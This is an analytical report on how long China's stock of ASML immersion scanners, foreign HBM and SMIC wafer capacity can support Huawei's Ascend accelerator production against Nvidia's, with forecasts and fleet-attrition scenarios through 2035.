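### When could Chinese scanners take over?

Forecasts for Chinese lithography range from 2027 to the 2040s, but much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different things.

| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's reported plan, cited by AI Futures Project | Mass production of 28 nm immersion scanners | As early as 2027 |
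| UBS, reported by TrendForce | High-volume production of immersion scanners | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, cited by AI Futures Project | Fully Chinese DUV scanners and "pre-commercial" EUV | By 2030 |
| Target proposed by Chinese academics and executives, cited by AI Futures Project | Trial run of an all-Chinese 7 nm line | By about 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm-capable immersion scanners in large-scale commercial use | 2032–2038 |
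| UBS, reported by TrendForce | EUV | Not before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV in large-scale use at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

AI Futures Project derives its dates from ASML's history. For immersion scanners it makes two pairs of estimates:

- The industry took 30 years to get from its first DUV research scanner in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, which gives 2032. Counting instead from ASML's first KrF scanner in 1991 and SMEE's in 2011 gives 2038.
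- Yuliangsheng's prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight years from there to launch the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di, which gives 2033. TSMC's 7 nm production came three years later, which gives 2036.

All four estimates rest on one company's experience, which is a weakness because a follower may not need as long as a pioneer. China knows which designs worked, can take apart the ASML machines it owns, and has hired former ASML staff. Its third national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its stated priorities. AI Futures Project adds that AI systems could speed up the software and simulation work, though engineers would still have to test the hardware. But inexperienced suppliers, export controls on complementary tools, and chipmakers' long habit of avoiding domestic scanners make it harder for China to catch up.

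The 2033 estimate seems the most relevant of the four for replacing worn-out machines. SMIC already has a working 7 nm-class process, so it would not need to repeat TSMC's three years of process development. It mainly needs a scanner about as good as the NXT:1980i.

UBS's forecast could be consistent with these dates. Its analysts compare China's present position with ASML's in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion scanner. ASML took another 11 years to reach the NXT:1980Di, and at the same pace from 2026, China would reach that level in 2037. China could therefore produce immersion scanners in volume by 2031, as UBS expects, and still lack one good enough for 7 nm-class chips.

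Patel's 2030 date is harder to compare because "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time between 2006 and 2019. *From Washington to Veldhoven*, from the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, summarises discussions in which several participants were more optimistic about China than any forecast in the table, putting its gap with the United States in chipmaking equipment closer to two years than ten. That estimate is believable for some etchers but very hard to reconcile with the evidence on scanners.

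Official announcements are weak evidence for or against progress. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Chinese firms and local governments gain recognition and funding by exaggerating their progress. Beijing's 2015 roadmap called for a domestic immersion scanner before 2025. SMIC began testing one in September 2025 and low-volume production followed in 2026, so the timetable slipped by less than critics might have expected. A reasonable guess is that Chinese scanners will do routine 28 nm work by about 2030 and some 7 nm-class layers in the first half of the 2030s.

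That would be soon enough if ASML kept servicing the fleet. The 179 scanners that China bought in 2024 and 2025 will be ten years old in 2034 and 2035, and most should last longer than that. Without ASML's service, if the fleet lost a fifth of its machines a year, it would lose about 69 in the first year after its spare parts ran out. That is nearly three times as many as Aishengna plans to build in 2026 and 2027 combined.

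## Do memory and packaging run out before the tools do?

Memory is running out first. Huawei built most of its 2024 and 2025 accelerators from finished foreign parts, with logic dies from TSMC and memory stacks mostly from Samsung. Analysts expect it to use up both stocks by the end of 2026, when most of China's immersion scanners will still have years of use left. Packaging wastes some of the scarce memory but does not yet seem to limit output.

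### Stocks of parts and stocks of machines

A scanner keeps printing wafers for years, but each stockpiled die is used up in one accelerator. At the 11 to 32 good dies per wafer assumed earlier for the 910C, three to nine immersion scanners could print as many Ascend dies each year as the 2.9 million or more that TSMC made for Huawei.

Finished parts also go out of date. TSMC's dies fit only the Ascend 910B and 910C. Most of the stockpiled memory came in 16 GB stacks, but the Ascend 950DT needs at least 24 GB at each of its four memory sites.

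Epoch AI says Huawei got the TSMC dies by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through an intermediary in 2024. At about $10,000 each, that would be 50,000 wafers, with room for about 4 million dies. Getting 2.9 million good dies from them would mean a yield of just over 70 percent, which is plausible for a mature process if Huawei also kept dies with one or two defective cores.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips contain about 2 million logic dies, so Huawei used about 2.5 million if a fifth of packages failed. If TSMC had made all of those dies, Huawei would have had about 450,000 TSMC dies left at the start of 2026, enough for about 180,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. This is consistent with Patel and colleagues' forecast that the stock would run out by the middle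 of the year. SMIC also made some of the dies, so the remainder was probably larger.

### How fast the foreign memory went

The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024, with a compliance deadline of 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They count 11.4 million stacks from Samsung in all, and 13 million from all sources. A 910C carries eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

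Epoch AI works out how much of this was left for 2026:

- Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. (The share is an assumption.)
- From late 2024 to the end of 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together hold 6.1 million stacks.
- Assuming that 80 percent of packages work, it used 7.6 million stacks to make them.
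- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out sooner, by the end of 2025. The disagreement may come from the chips Huawei shipped earlier in 2024, most of which Epoch AI leaves out. If those chips drew on the same 13 million stacks, Huawei's shipments over the two years would have used nearly 10 million, and other Chinese companies' 20 percent share would account for most of the rest. By either count, the stock doesn't last beyond 2026.

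### Why HBM is hard to make

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies joined by thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. The dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to perform better, so fewer pass testing. Stacking causes more losses because some dies crack, warp or bond badly, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack.

CXMT has trouble both making DRAM dies and stacking them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, model a yield of 35 percent for the dies and 70 percent for stacking them eight high, or about 25 percent overall. That stacking yield implies that each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, stacking 12 layers would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

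Later reporting supports the overall figure. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a newer generation, by the end of the year, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable. The market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea, gets about 70 percent usable output. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

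CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer, and in the 2026 memory shortage it earns better margins. The company's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They forecast 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they expect the government to press for more HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, will produce a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

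By a rough estimate from these forecasts, one memory wafer supplies about three finished 950DT accelerators. An HBM stack usually covers about 120 mm², so a wafer holds about 530 dies. At the yields that Wang and colleagues model, those dies make 16 working eight-high stacks. Each 950DT needs four stacks, and packaging losses reduce the output from four accelerators to about three.

Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so chips finished in 2026 depend on wafers that CXMT started before August, when its output was far below 30,000 a month. If that output grew steadily, and Huawei received three-quarters of it plus all of XMC's, Huawei would have enough memory for 240,000 to 300,000 950DTs in 2026. The same calculation gives about a million in 2027. If CXMT keeps to the forecast, Huawei's shortage should therefore be worst from when its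 stock of foreign memory runs out until the middle of 2027.

CXMT may already be behind. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3 was delayed to the second half of 2026. Downing (2026) found in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping memory under its own brand without naming the manufacturer.

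### Where the 2026 Ascends get their memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It reached that number by working through the possible sources of memory one at a time, and the total matches what the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship.

| Accelerators | Model | Memory | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 950PR | 128 GB, not HBM, 1.6 TB/s | Probably CXMT |
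| 430,000 | 910C | 128 GB of HBM, 3.2 TB/s | Pre-2025 stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | 950DT | 96 GB of HBM, 4 TB/s | CXMT and XMC |
| 80,000 | 950DT | 96 GB of HBM, 4 TB/s | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The rows are not equally reliable. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The 910C figure adds 150,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, to the 280,000 that the old stock could supply. Epoch calls those estimates highly speculative. It took two Samsung distributors whose monthly revenue had jumped, treated the excess as sales of restricted HBM, and divided by an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Some of that revenue could have been legitimate. The figure of 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM looks optimistic for the calendar year if Downing is right about volume production.

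Only 16 percent of the accelerators use Chinese HBM. The share that Huawei can't repeat is larger when measured by computing power than by number of chips, because the older 910C is more powerful than the 950. A 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and a 950 has about 0.5 times. The 910Cs therefore provide nearly two-fifths of the computing power that Huawei will add in 2026, and almost all of their memory comes from a stock that is running out or from smuggling.

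Smuggling HBM may also become harder. Wang and colleagues report that some still reaches China through companies in third countries, sometimes inside partly built modules from which Chinese firms recover it. But *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报), quotes the analyst Lin Meibing as saying Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have already reserved nearly all the HBM3E that foreign makers can produce in 2027.

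### What slower memory costs

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the HBM shortage. The chip's two versions have the same logic dies. The 950PR, which went into mass production first, seems to use memory closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones and laptops. CXMT already made LPDDR in quantity. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HBM, but Epoch AI infers that it isn't, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies for HBM. It could also be a custom design between LPDDR and HBM.

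Slow memory hurts a language model much more when it writes an answer than when it processes the prompt. Processing the prompt, called prefill, takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode, and must read its weights from memory again for each token. If a model must read 80 GB per token, a chip with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth can produce at most 20 tokens a second for each user, while one with 4 TB/s can produce up to 50. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but doesn't make any user's answer arrive faster.

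Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory in 2025 as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will make about 750,000 with HBM, even with the last of the stock and some smuggling, so the prediction about HBM was sound. Huawei can make the other 750,000 because it found a use for slower memory. These chips are useful for prefill, but a data centre also needs chips for decode, and Huawei will make fewer than half as many 950DTs (for decode) as 950PRs (for prefill).

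Card prices reflect how scarce fast memory has become. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the 950DT card sells for more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20 to 50 percent in two months. The 950PR, which has the same logic dies, sells for a little over 80,000 yuan (about $12,000). Most of the $25,000 difference presumably reflects memory, because HBM on China's grey market costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The 950DT's price is nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed, so its logic dies make up an even smaller share of the price, about 2 percent assuming pessimistic yields.

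### What packaging wastes

An accelerator's logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring. Testing each part beforehand keeps most faulty ones out of the package, but assembly can still leave a bad connection.

The risk of a packaging failure grows with the number of parts. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of the ten is attached successfully 98 percent of the time, 82 percent of packages work, close to the 80 percent that Epoch AI assumes. A 950DT has six such parts, so the same success rate gives 89 percent. A future package with four logic dies and twelve stacks would have a yield of 72 percent. Huawei has published no packaging yield, so the 98 percent is only an illustration.

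When memory is short, the memory stacks lost in failed packages matter more than the money lost. In Epoch AI's account of the foreign stock, these failures used up about 1.5 million stacks, enough for another 190,000 910Cs. Raising the packaging yield from 80 to 90 percent would let Huawei make an eighth more accelerators from the same memory.

Packaging capacity looks less tight. China has been a major chip assembler for decades, and export controls don't cover many of the machines involved. Economic Observer reports that JCET, a large Chinese packaging company, raised its 2026 investment plan from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mainly for advanced packaging. Lin ranks HBM as the worst bottleneck for Chinese AI chips, ahead of advanced logic, and Economic Observer describes packaging as under less pressure than either.

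### Is SMIC still a bottleneck?

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop limiting Ascend production. They estimated that Chinese fabs could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, while CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax its controls on HBM, but not on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

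Five million 910Cs need 10 million good dies. SMIC could probably make the roughly 26,000 wafers a month this takes at 32 good dies per wafer, but not the roughly 76,000 it takes at 11. The 5 million figure therefore depends on SMIC's yields and on Huawei selling partly damaged dies. A supply-chain source gave some support for the second condition, telling 经济观察报 that Chinese chip designers usually sort out dies that miss the top specification and sell them in cut-down versions.

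Reports from 2026, including Liang and Li's account of the queue at SMIC, describe a shortage of wafers as well. Lin says customers have already claimed nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and substantial new capacity will arrive only in the second half. SMIC has slowed its own engineering and research wafers to make room for urgent orders, though its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, linked those orders to companion chips, which mostly use older processes.

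Both accounts could be true, because they describe different companies. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese business column, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43 percent and Cambricon's at 11 percent. If SMIC can start 30,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month, Huawei gets 13,000 to 26,000. The 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 2.7 million logic dies, including those lost in packaging. Huawei's wafers would cover that even at a yield of 6 to 12 percent, or 12 to 24 percent if half the wafers went to phone chips. A defect density of 0.3 per square centimetre gives a yield of 30 percent. Huawei will therefore probably run short of memory before wafers, unless yields on N+3 are very poor. Smaller designers share the capacity that Huawei and Cambricon leave, and many may run short of wafers first.

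Wafers could become the tighter limit for Huawei too. Each 950PR takes as much logic silicon as a 950DT but no HBM, so the more Huawei relies on slower memory, the more its output depends on SMIC. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could also increase demand for SMIC's wafers. Until then, foreign fabs could make chips at 16 nm and below for Chinese designers if they or an approved packaging company certified that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Designers now need an official classification or a licence, and TSMC has reportedly paused the affected orders. SMIC may therefore have to make more phone chips for companies that have relied on TSMC, although moving a design to a new fab takes months of rework.

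SMIC can't expand quickly to absorb these orders. Some of the equipment it buys takes more than 24 months to arrive, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). Zhao doesn't expect memory supply to catch up with demand until the middle or second half of 2028.

### Memory needs scanners too

CXMT has no EUV scanners either, so it has to multipattern the dies in its HBM, as Wccftech notes. Logic and memory therefore use the same fleet of immersion scanners. If each DRAM wafer needs 20 immersion exposures, as guessed earlier, the memory for one 950DT takes about six passes through a scanner, while its logic dies take about three. Memory takes more mostly because CXMT's HBM yields are so low.

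Making a million 950DTs a year would occupy only about six scanners, four of them for memory. Even the 100,000 HBM wafers a month forecast for 2028 would need only about 17 scanners. CXMT's immediate problems are yield, stacking and the tools for converting DRAM lines to HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that three Chinese companies, Naura among them, are developing machines to assemble HBM stacks.

Immersion scanners could run short around 2030 if China meets its goals for both DRAM and advanced logic. Epoch AI cites estimates that Chinese DRAM makers could reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year. At 20 exposures per wafer, they would need about 230 scanners. The reported goal for advanced logic would require another 208, bringing the total to nearly 100 more than the fleet of 343, before counting flash memory or 28 nm chips. At 10 exposures per DRAM wafer, the fleet could just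 meet both goals, with about 20 scanners left for everything else.

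## How long can the stockpile support AI chips that matter at the frontier?

Even without servicing from ASML, China's immersion scanners could probably print enough logic dies every year until 2035 for a training run of today's largest size. They could match a tenth of Nvidia's output only until about 2031, because Nvidia is growing so quickly. They can't print a chip as good as Nvidia's, and buying more scanners wouldn't change that. These limits cover only printing, and Huawei's actual output is far lower, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

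### What counts as the frontier

"Frontier-relevant" can mean that a country has enough computing power for one leading training run, that it makes a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, or that each of its chips performs as well as Nvidia's.

AI companies train a leading model on a single cluster of many thousands of chips, which work together for weeks or months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the leading American runs use about 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and projects that clusters will grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. Because GPUs differ a lot in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 is worth about 3.9 H100s. A cluster of 500,000 new chips therefore comes to roughly 2 million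 H100-equivalents, which is a demanding figure for a single run.

A tenth of Nvidia's output is a reasonable threshold for a meaningful share, though any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A country producing far less would struggle to supply its own AI companies, let alone export chips. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so the threshold is about 2.3 million. That is less than a tenth of world output, because Google and AMD also make AI chips.

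For a one-for-one match, the current yardstick is Nvidia's B300.

| Meaning of "frontier-relevant" | Figure for 2026 | Huawei in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | About 2 million H100-equivalents in one cluster | 0.88 million made in the year |
| A meaningful share of output | 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year | 0.88 million, under 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Chips that match one for one | 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second (B300) | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) |

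Huawei would need more than two years of production at its 2026 rate to fill the 2-million cluster. China as a whole is closer, because it also has foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, which implies a total of about 2 million. Those chips are spread across many companies, so no single company could use them all in one training run.

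Under a US rule of January 2026, China could legally import chips equivalent to nearly 900,000 Nvidia H200s, according to CNAS (2026), or 2.3 million if Washington allowed every newly eligible sale. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 but more memory, so even the lower figure about equals Huawei's entire output for 2026. China's ability to attempt a single frontier training run has so far depended much more on foreign chips than on its stock of scanners.

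Having enough chips also doesn't guarantee they will work as one machine. Huawei plans to ship systems that link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, which on paper equal about 1,200 B300s. Epoch AI notes that Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance depends on how the software distributes work among them. Huawei's software is also far less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

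### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's total. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips (5.9 million against 1.5 million), and each is about seven times as powerful on paper.

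The Huawei figure starts from the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI counted by memory source. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from estimates of the world's HBM output and assumes that Nvidia takes 52 percent of it in 2026 and 44 percent in the next two years. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 910C can't do 8-bit arithmetic natively, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16-bit instead. Huawei's total is roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, from 1.07 million Ascend 950s at about half an H100 each and 430,000 910Cs at about 0.8 each.

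This measure favors Huawei because it counts peak arithmetic and ignores software, where Nvidia has a large advantage. Other estimates are lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose figures the Hudson Institute quotes, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million it expects for the United States. At 4-bit precision, the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's count would alone equal about 160,000 B300s, so the Institute for Progress probably expects Huawei to make fewer chips than Epoch AI counts. Fedasiuk and Torres, in their American Enterprise Institute report, also put China at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

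Huawei's share will probably fall when its foreign memory runs out. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The confidence intervals are wide, but even at their extremes, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's.

The 1 percent figure leaves out accelerators with slower memory, which Chinese factories can also supply. The 750,000 Ascend 950PRs planned for 2026 amount to about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM brings the total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. China could therefore do somewhat better than 1 percent with its own parts if Huawei kept making chips like the 950PR. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no plan to do so,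 though a bad enough memory shortage could change that.

Huawei also looks better when output is measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028 on this measure.

Epoch AI also tests two much more favourable cases:

- Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. Its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI calls the quantity implausible.
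- Chinese factories reach 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

If a DRAM wafer needs 20 immersion exposures, as guessed earlier, the 2 million wafers a month in the second case would occupy about 330 scanners, nearly all that China has. At 10 exposures, they would occupy about 165. This case, which brings Huawei past a tenth of Nvidia's 2028 output, may therefore need more scanners than China can spare, mostly to make memory.

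Epoch AI judges that individual Chinese chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and will stay there until at least 2030. The Ascend 950 still falls short of the H100 of 2022, and the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 should be the 970, due in late 2028. Even with a steady lag in years, Epoch AI expects the performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, because Nvidia's next generation is a particularly large step.

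The lag persists partly because TSMC improves its processes about as fast as SMIC does, so SMIC's transistor density stays at about half of TSMC's best. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of logic in Feynman, its 2028 generation. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman would then have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for an Ascend on SMIC's next process.

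### How many machines will be left in 2035?

The estimates below start from the 296 scanners in WinFuture's breakdown that can make 7 nm-class chips. They treat these as the fleet at the end of 2026 and leave out anything that arrived during the year. They cover three scenarios:

- Imports stop, but ASML keeps servicing the fleet. China received about 256 immersion scanners from 2022 to 2025, so at least 40 of the 296 are older than that. These 40 retire at a steady rate between 2030 and 2035, at around 15 years old, and the others keep running.
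- Imports and service both stop. Stored parts and local repairs keep the whole fleet going for three years, and from 2030 it shrinks by 5, 15 or 30 percent a year.
- China keeps importing about 90 machines a year, with normal service. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) reports purchases of up to that number. Older machines retire as they do when only imports stop.

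The three-year buffer is a generous assumption, because the reported three-year stockpile consists of scanners for expansion, not spare parts.

The last column shows how many advanced wafers the fleet could process, assuming a quarter of the machines print 7 nm-class logic, at about 2,400 wafer starts a month each, while the rest make memory and ordinary chips.

| Scenario | End of 2029 | End of 2032 | End of 2035 | Advanced wafers a month, end of 2035 |
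|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imports, normal service | 296 | 276 | 256 | 154,000 |
| No imports or service, 5% lost a year | 296 | 254 | 218 | 131,000 |
| No imports or service, 15% lost a year | 296 | 182 | 112 | 67,000 |
| No imports or service, 30% lost a year | 296 | 102 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 90 imports a year, normal service | 566 | 816 | 1,066 | 640,000 |

These are original estimates, not published forecasts, and the loss rates are assumptions.

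If the fleet loses 15 percent of its machines a year, about 131 remain at the end of 2034, after five years of losses. A quarter of them is 33, just enough to print the 80,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. At 30 percent a year, a quarter of the fleet falls below that capacity in 2032, and by the end of 2035 it could print only about as many wafers as SMIC's 7 nm lines did in mid-2025. The government could still order all 35 machines left by then to print advanced logic, which would give 84,000 wafers a month, but it would have to find other machines for memory and car chips.

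The forecast effect of ending ASML's service in China depends heavily on how well local engineers can maintain the machines. If they can hold losses to 5 percent, China would lose only 38 machines by 2035 because of the cutoff. At 30 percent, it would lose more than 200. A machine may also lose the accuracy needed for 7 nm-class work before it stops running.

The table leaves out Chinese-made scanners. AI Futures Project's estimates of when 7 nm-capable ones will arrive cluster around 2035, so Chinese scanners would do little of the most demanding work in this period. They could still take over easier jobs. If Aishengna built the 20 machines it plans for 2027 and 20 more each year through 2035, it would have built 180, equivalent to about 90 of ASML's if they run at half the speed. In the 15 percent case, they would raise the fleet's total capacity at the end of 2035 by four-fifths.

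The import case is probably too high. It assumes that China keeps buying at its 2024 and 2025 pace, which would cost nearly $7 billion a year, but China's share of ASML's sales fell sharply in the first half of 2026.

### Why the chips may go out of date first

Most of these scenarios leave plenty of machines for making 7 nm-class chips, but it is less certain how much those chips will be worth by then. @lithos_graphein, who opposes cutting off ASML's service, argues that time is "Washington's friend" because the chips China makes with its present tools will become obsolete.

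With the usual mid-range assumptions (50 exposures per wafer, 60 percent real use and 43 good dies per wafer), one scanner can print the logic for about 620,000 Ascend 950s a year. That is about 310,000 H100-equivalents, so three scanners could print the logic for everything Huawei will make in 2026. The table gives the number of scanners needed to match a tenth of Nvidia's output. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2028 and assumes that Nvidia's output grows by 25 or 50 percent a year after that. Both rates are much slower than the growth Epoch AI expects between 2026 and 2028, when output roughly doubles each year.

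| Year | Scanners needed if Nvidia grows 25% a year after 2028 | Scanners needed if it grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 | 7 |
| 2028 | 32 | 32 |
| 2030 | 50 | 73 |
| 2032 | 79 | 163 |
| 2035 | 154 | 551 |

A quarter of today's fleet is 74 scanners. Even if ASML services all of them, their output falls below a tenth of Nvidia's in 2030 if Nvidia's output grows by 50 percent a year, and in 2032 if it grows by 25 percent. Without service, losing 15 or 30 percent of the fleet a year brings the date forward by at most a year. Nvidia's growth therefore matters more than wear, at least when spare parts last three years. With no spare parts and losses of 30 percent a year starting in 2027, the shortfall would come in 2029, mainly because of wear.

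China could put off the date by two or three years either by giving half the fleet to AI logic or by doubling the number of good dies per wafer. Huawei could roughly double that number by selling dies with one or two dead cores, if it doesn't already, or SMIC could do so by cutting its defect density to the level of a mature process. Denser circuits would help less, because SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors in the same area. Huawei plans to improve performance mostly by putting more silicon in each package, which takes more wafers.

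Older logic also makes poor use of scarce memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's in 2026, and that the ratio will be about 9 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falls from 73 times to 11 times if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM. China could therefore solve much of its memory shortage and still trail, because Huawei's chips would provide less computing power per stack.

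An AI company that can't buy anything better will still use a slow chip as long as the chip's work is worth more than the electricity it uses. According to a December 2025 report summarised by TrendForce, chips made with multipatterning use more energy, but China is adding energy capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. Cheap power would let Chinese data centres keep old chips running for longer than American ones might. A 2035 Ascend still wouldn't be competitive with an Nvidia chip from the same year, but cheap power could make large numbers of Ascends useful for serving models to users.

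The training-run threshold is also rising. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of GPUs by 2030 if current trends continue. Three million chips of the kind Nvidia made in 2026 would equal about 12 million H100-equivalents. Printing the logic for that many in one year would take about 39 scanners, which China would still have in 2030 in every scenario. Memory would be much harder to obtain, since 12 million H100-equivalents is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Huawei in 2030 under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory.

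Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) quotes a TrendForce analyst who predicts "steady, incremental optimization" of China's chip supply chain over the next five years instead of a leap to leading processes. It also reports that SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves to quadruple patterning. If that continues, each scanner will print fewer working dies than assumed here, and the shortfall against Nvidia will come sooner.

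### Could more purchases close the gap?

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, the policy group that counted the 343 scanners, is much more concerned about timing. It projects that continued purchases could let China close the gap within five to ten years.

The projection is plausible if we consider only scanners. With 90 imports a year, China would have about 730 capable scanners in five years and about 1,160 in ten. If a quarter of them printed Ascend 950 dies, China could make about 57 million H100-equivalents a year after five years and 90 million after ten. Nvidia will make nearly 100 million in 2028, so China would come close to Nvidia's 2028 output by 2036.

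By the same arithmetic, though, China already has enough scanners. A quarter of the present fleet could print about 23 million H100-equivalents a year, as many as Nvidia will make in 2026, yet Huawei will make less than a twentieth of that. So a shortage of scanners can't be what keeps Huawei so far behind, and adding more wouldn't by itself close the gap.

For the projection to come true, other equipment and fab capacity would have to grow at the same rate. A quarter of 1,160 scanners could print about 700,000 advanced wafers a month. At SEMI's ratio of machines to wafers, that output would require about 35,000 machines of all kinds, including many that SMIC has found harder to get than scanners. SMIC would have to add about 65,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity every year, more than three times the 15,000 to 20,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast. Hua Hong and Huawei's fabs could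 take on part of the expansion, but they have less experience with 7 nm-class production.

Memory production would have to grow even faster. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, 600,000 HBM wafers a month are enough for 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, 90 million a year would take 3 to 4.5 million HBM wafers a month, two to three times the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast for all Chinese DRAM in 2030. Better designs and yields would lower the figure, but probably not enough to make it realistic within ten years. Huawei could use slower memory for some chips, but those chips would suit a narrower range of work.

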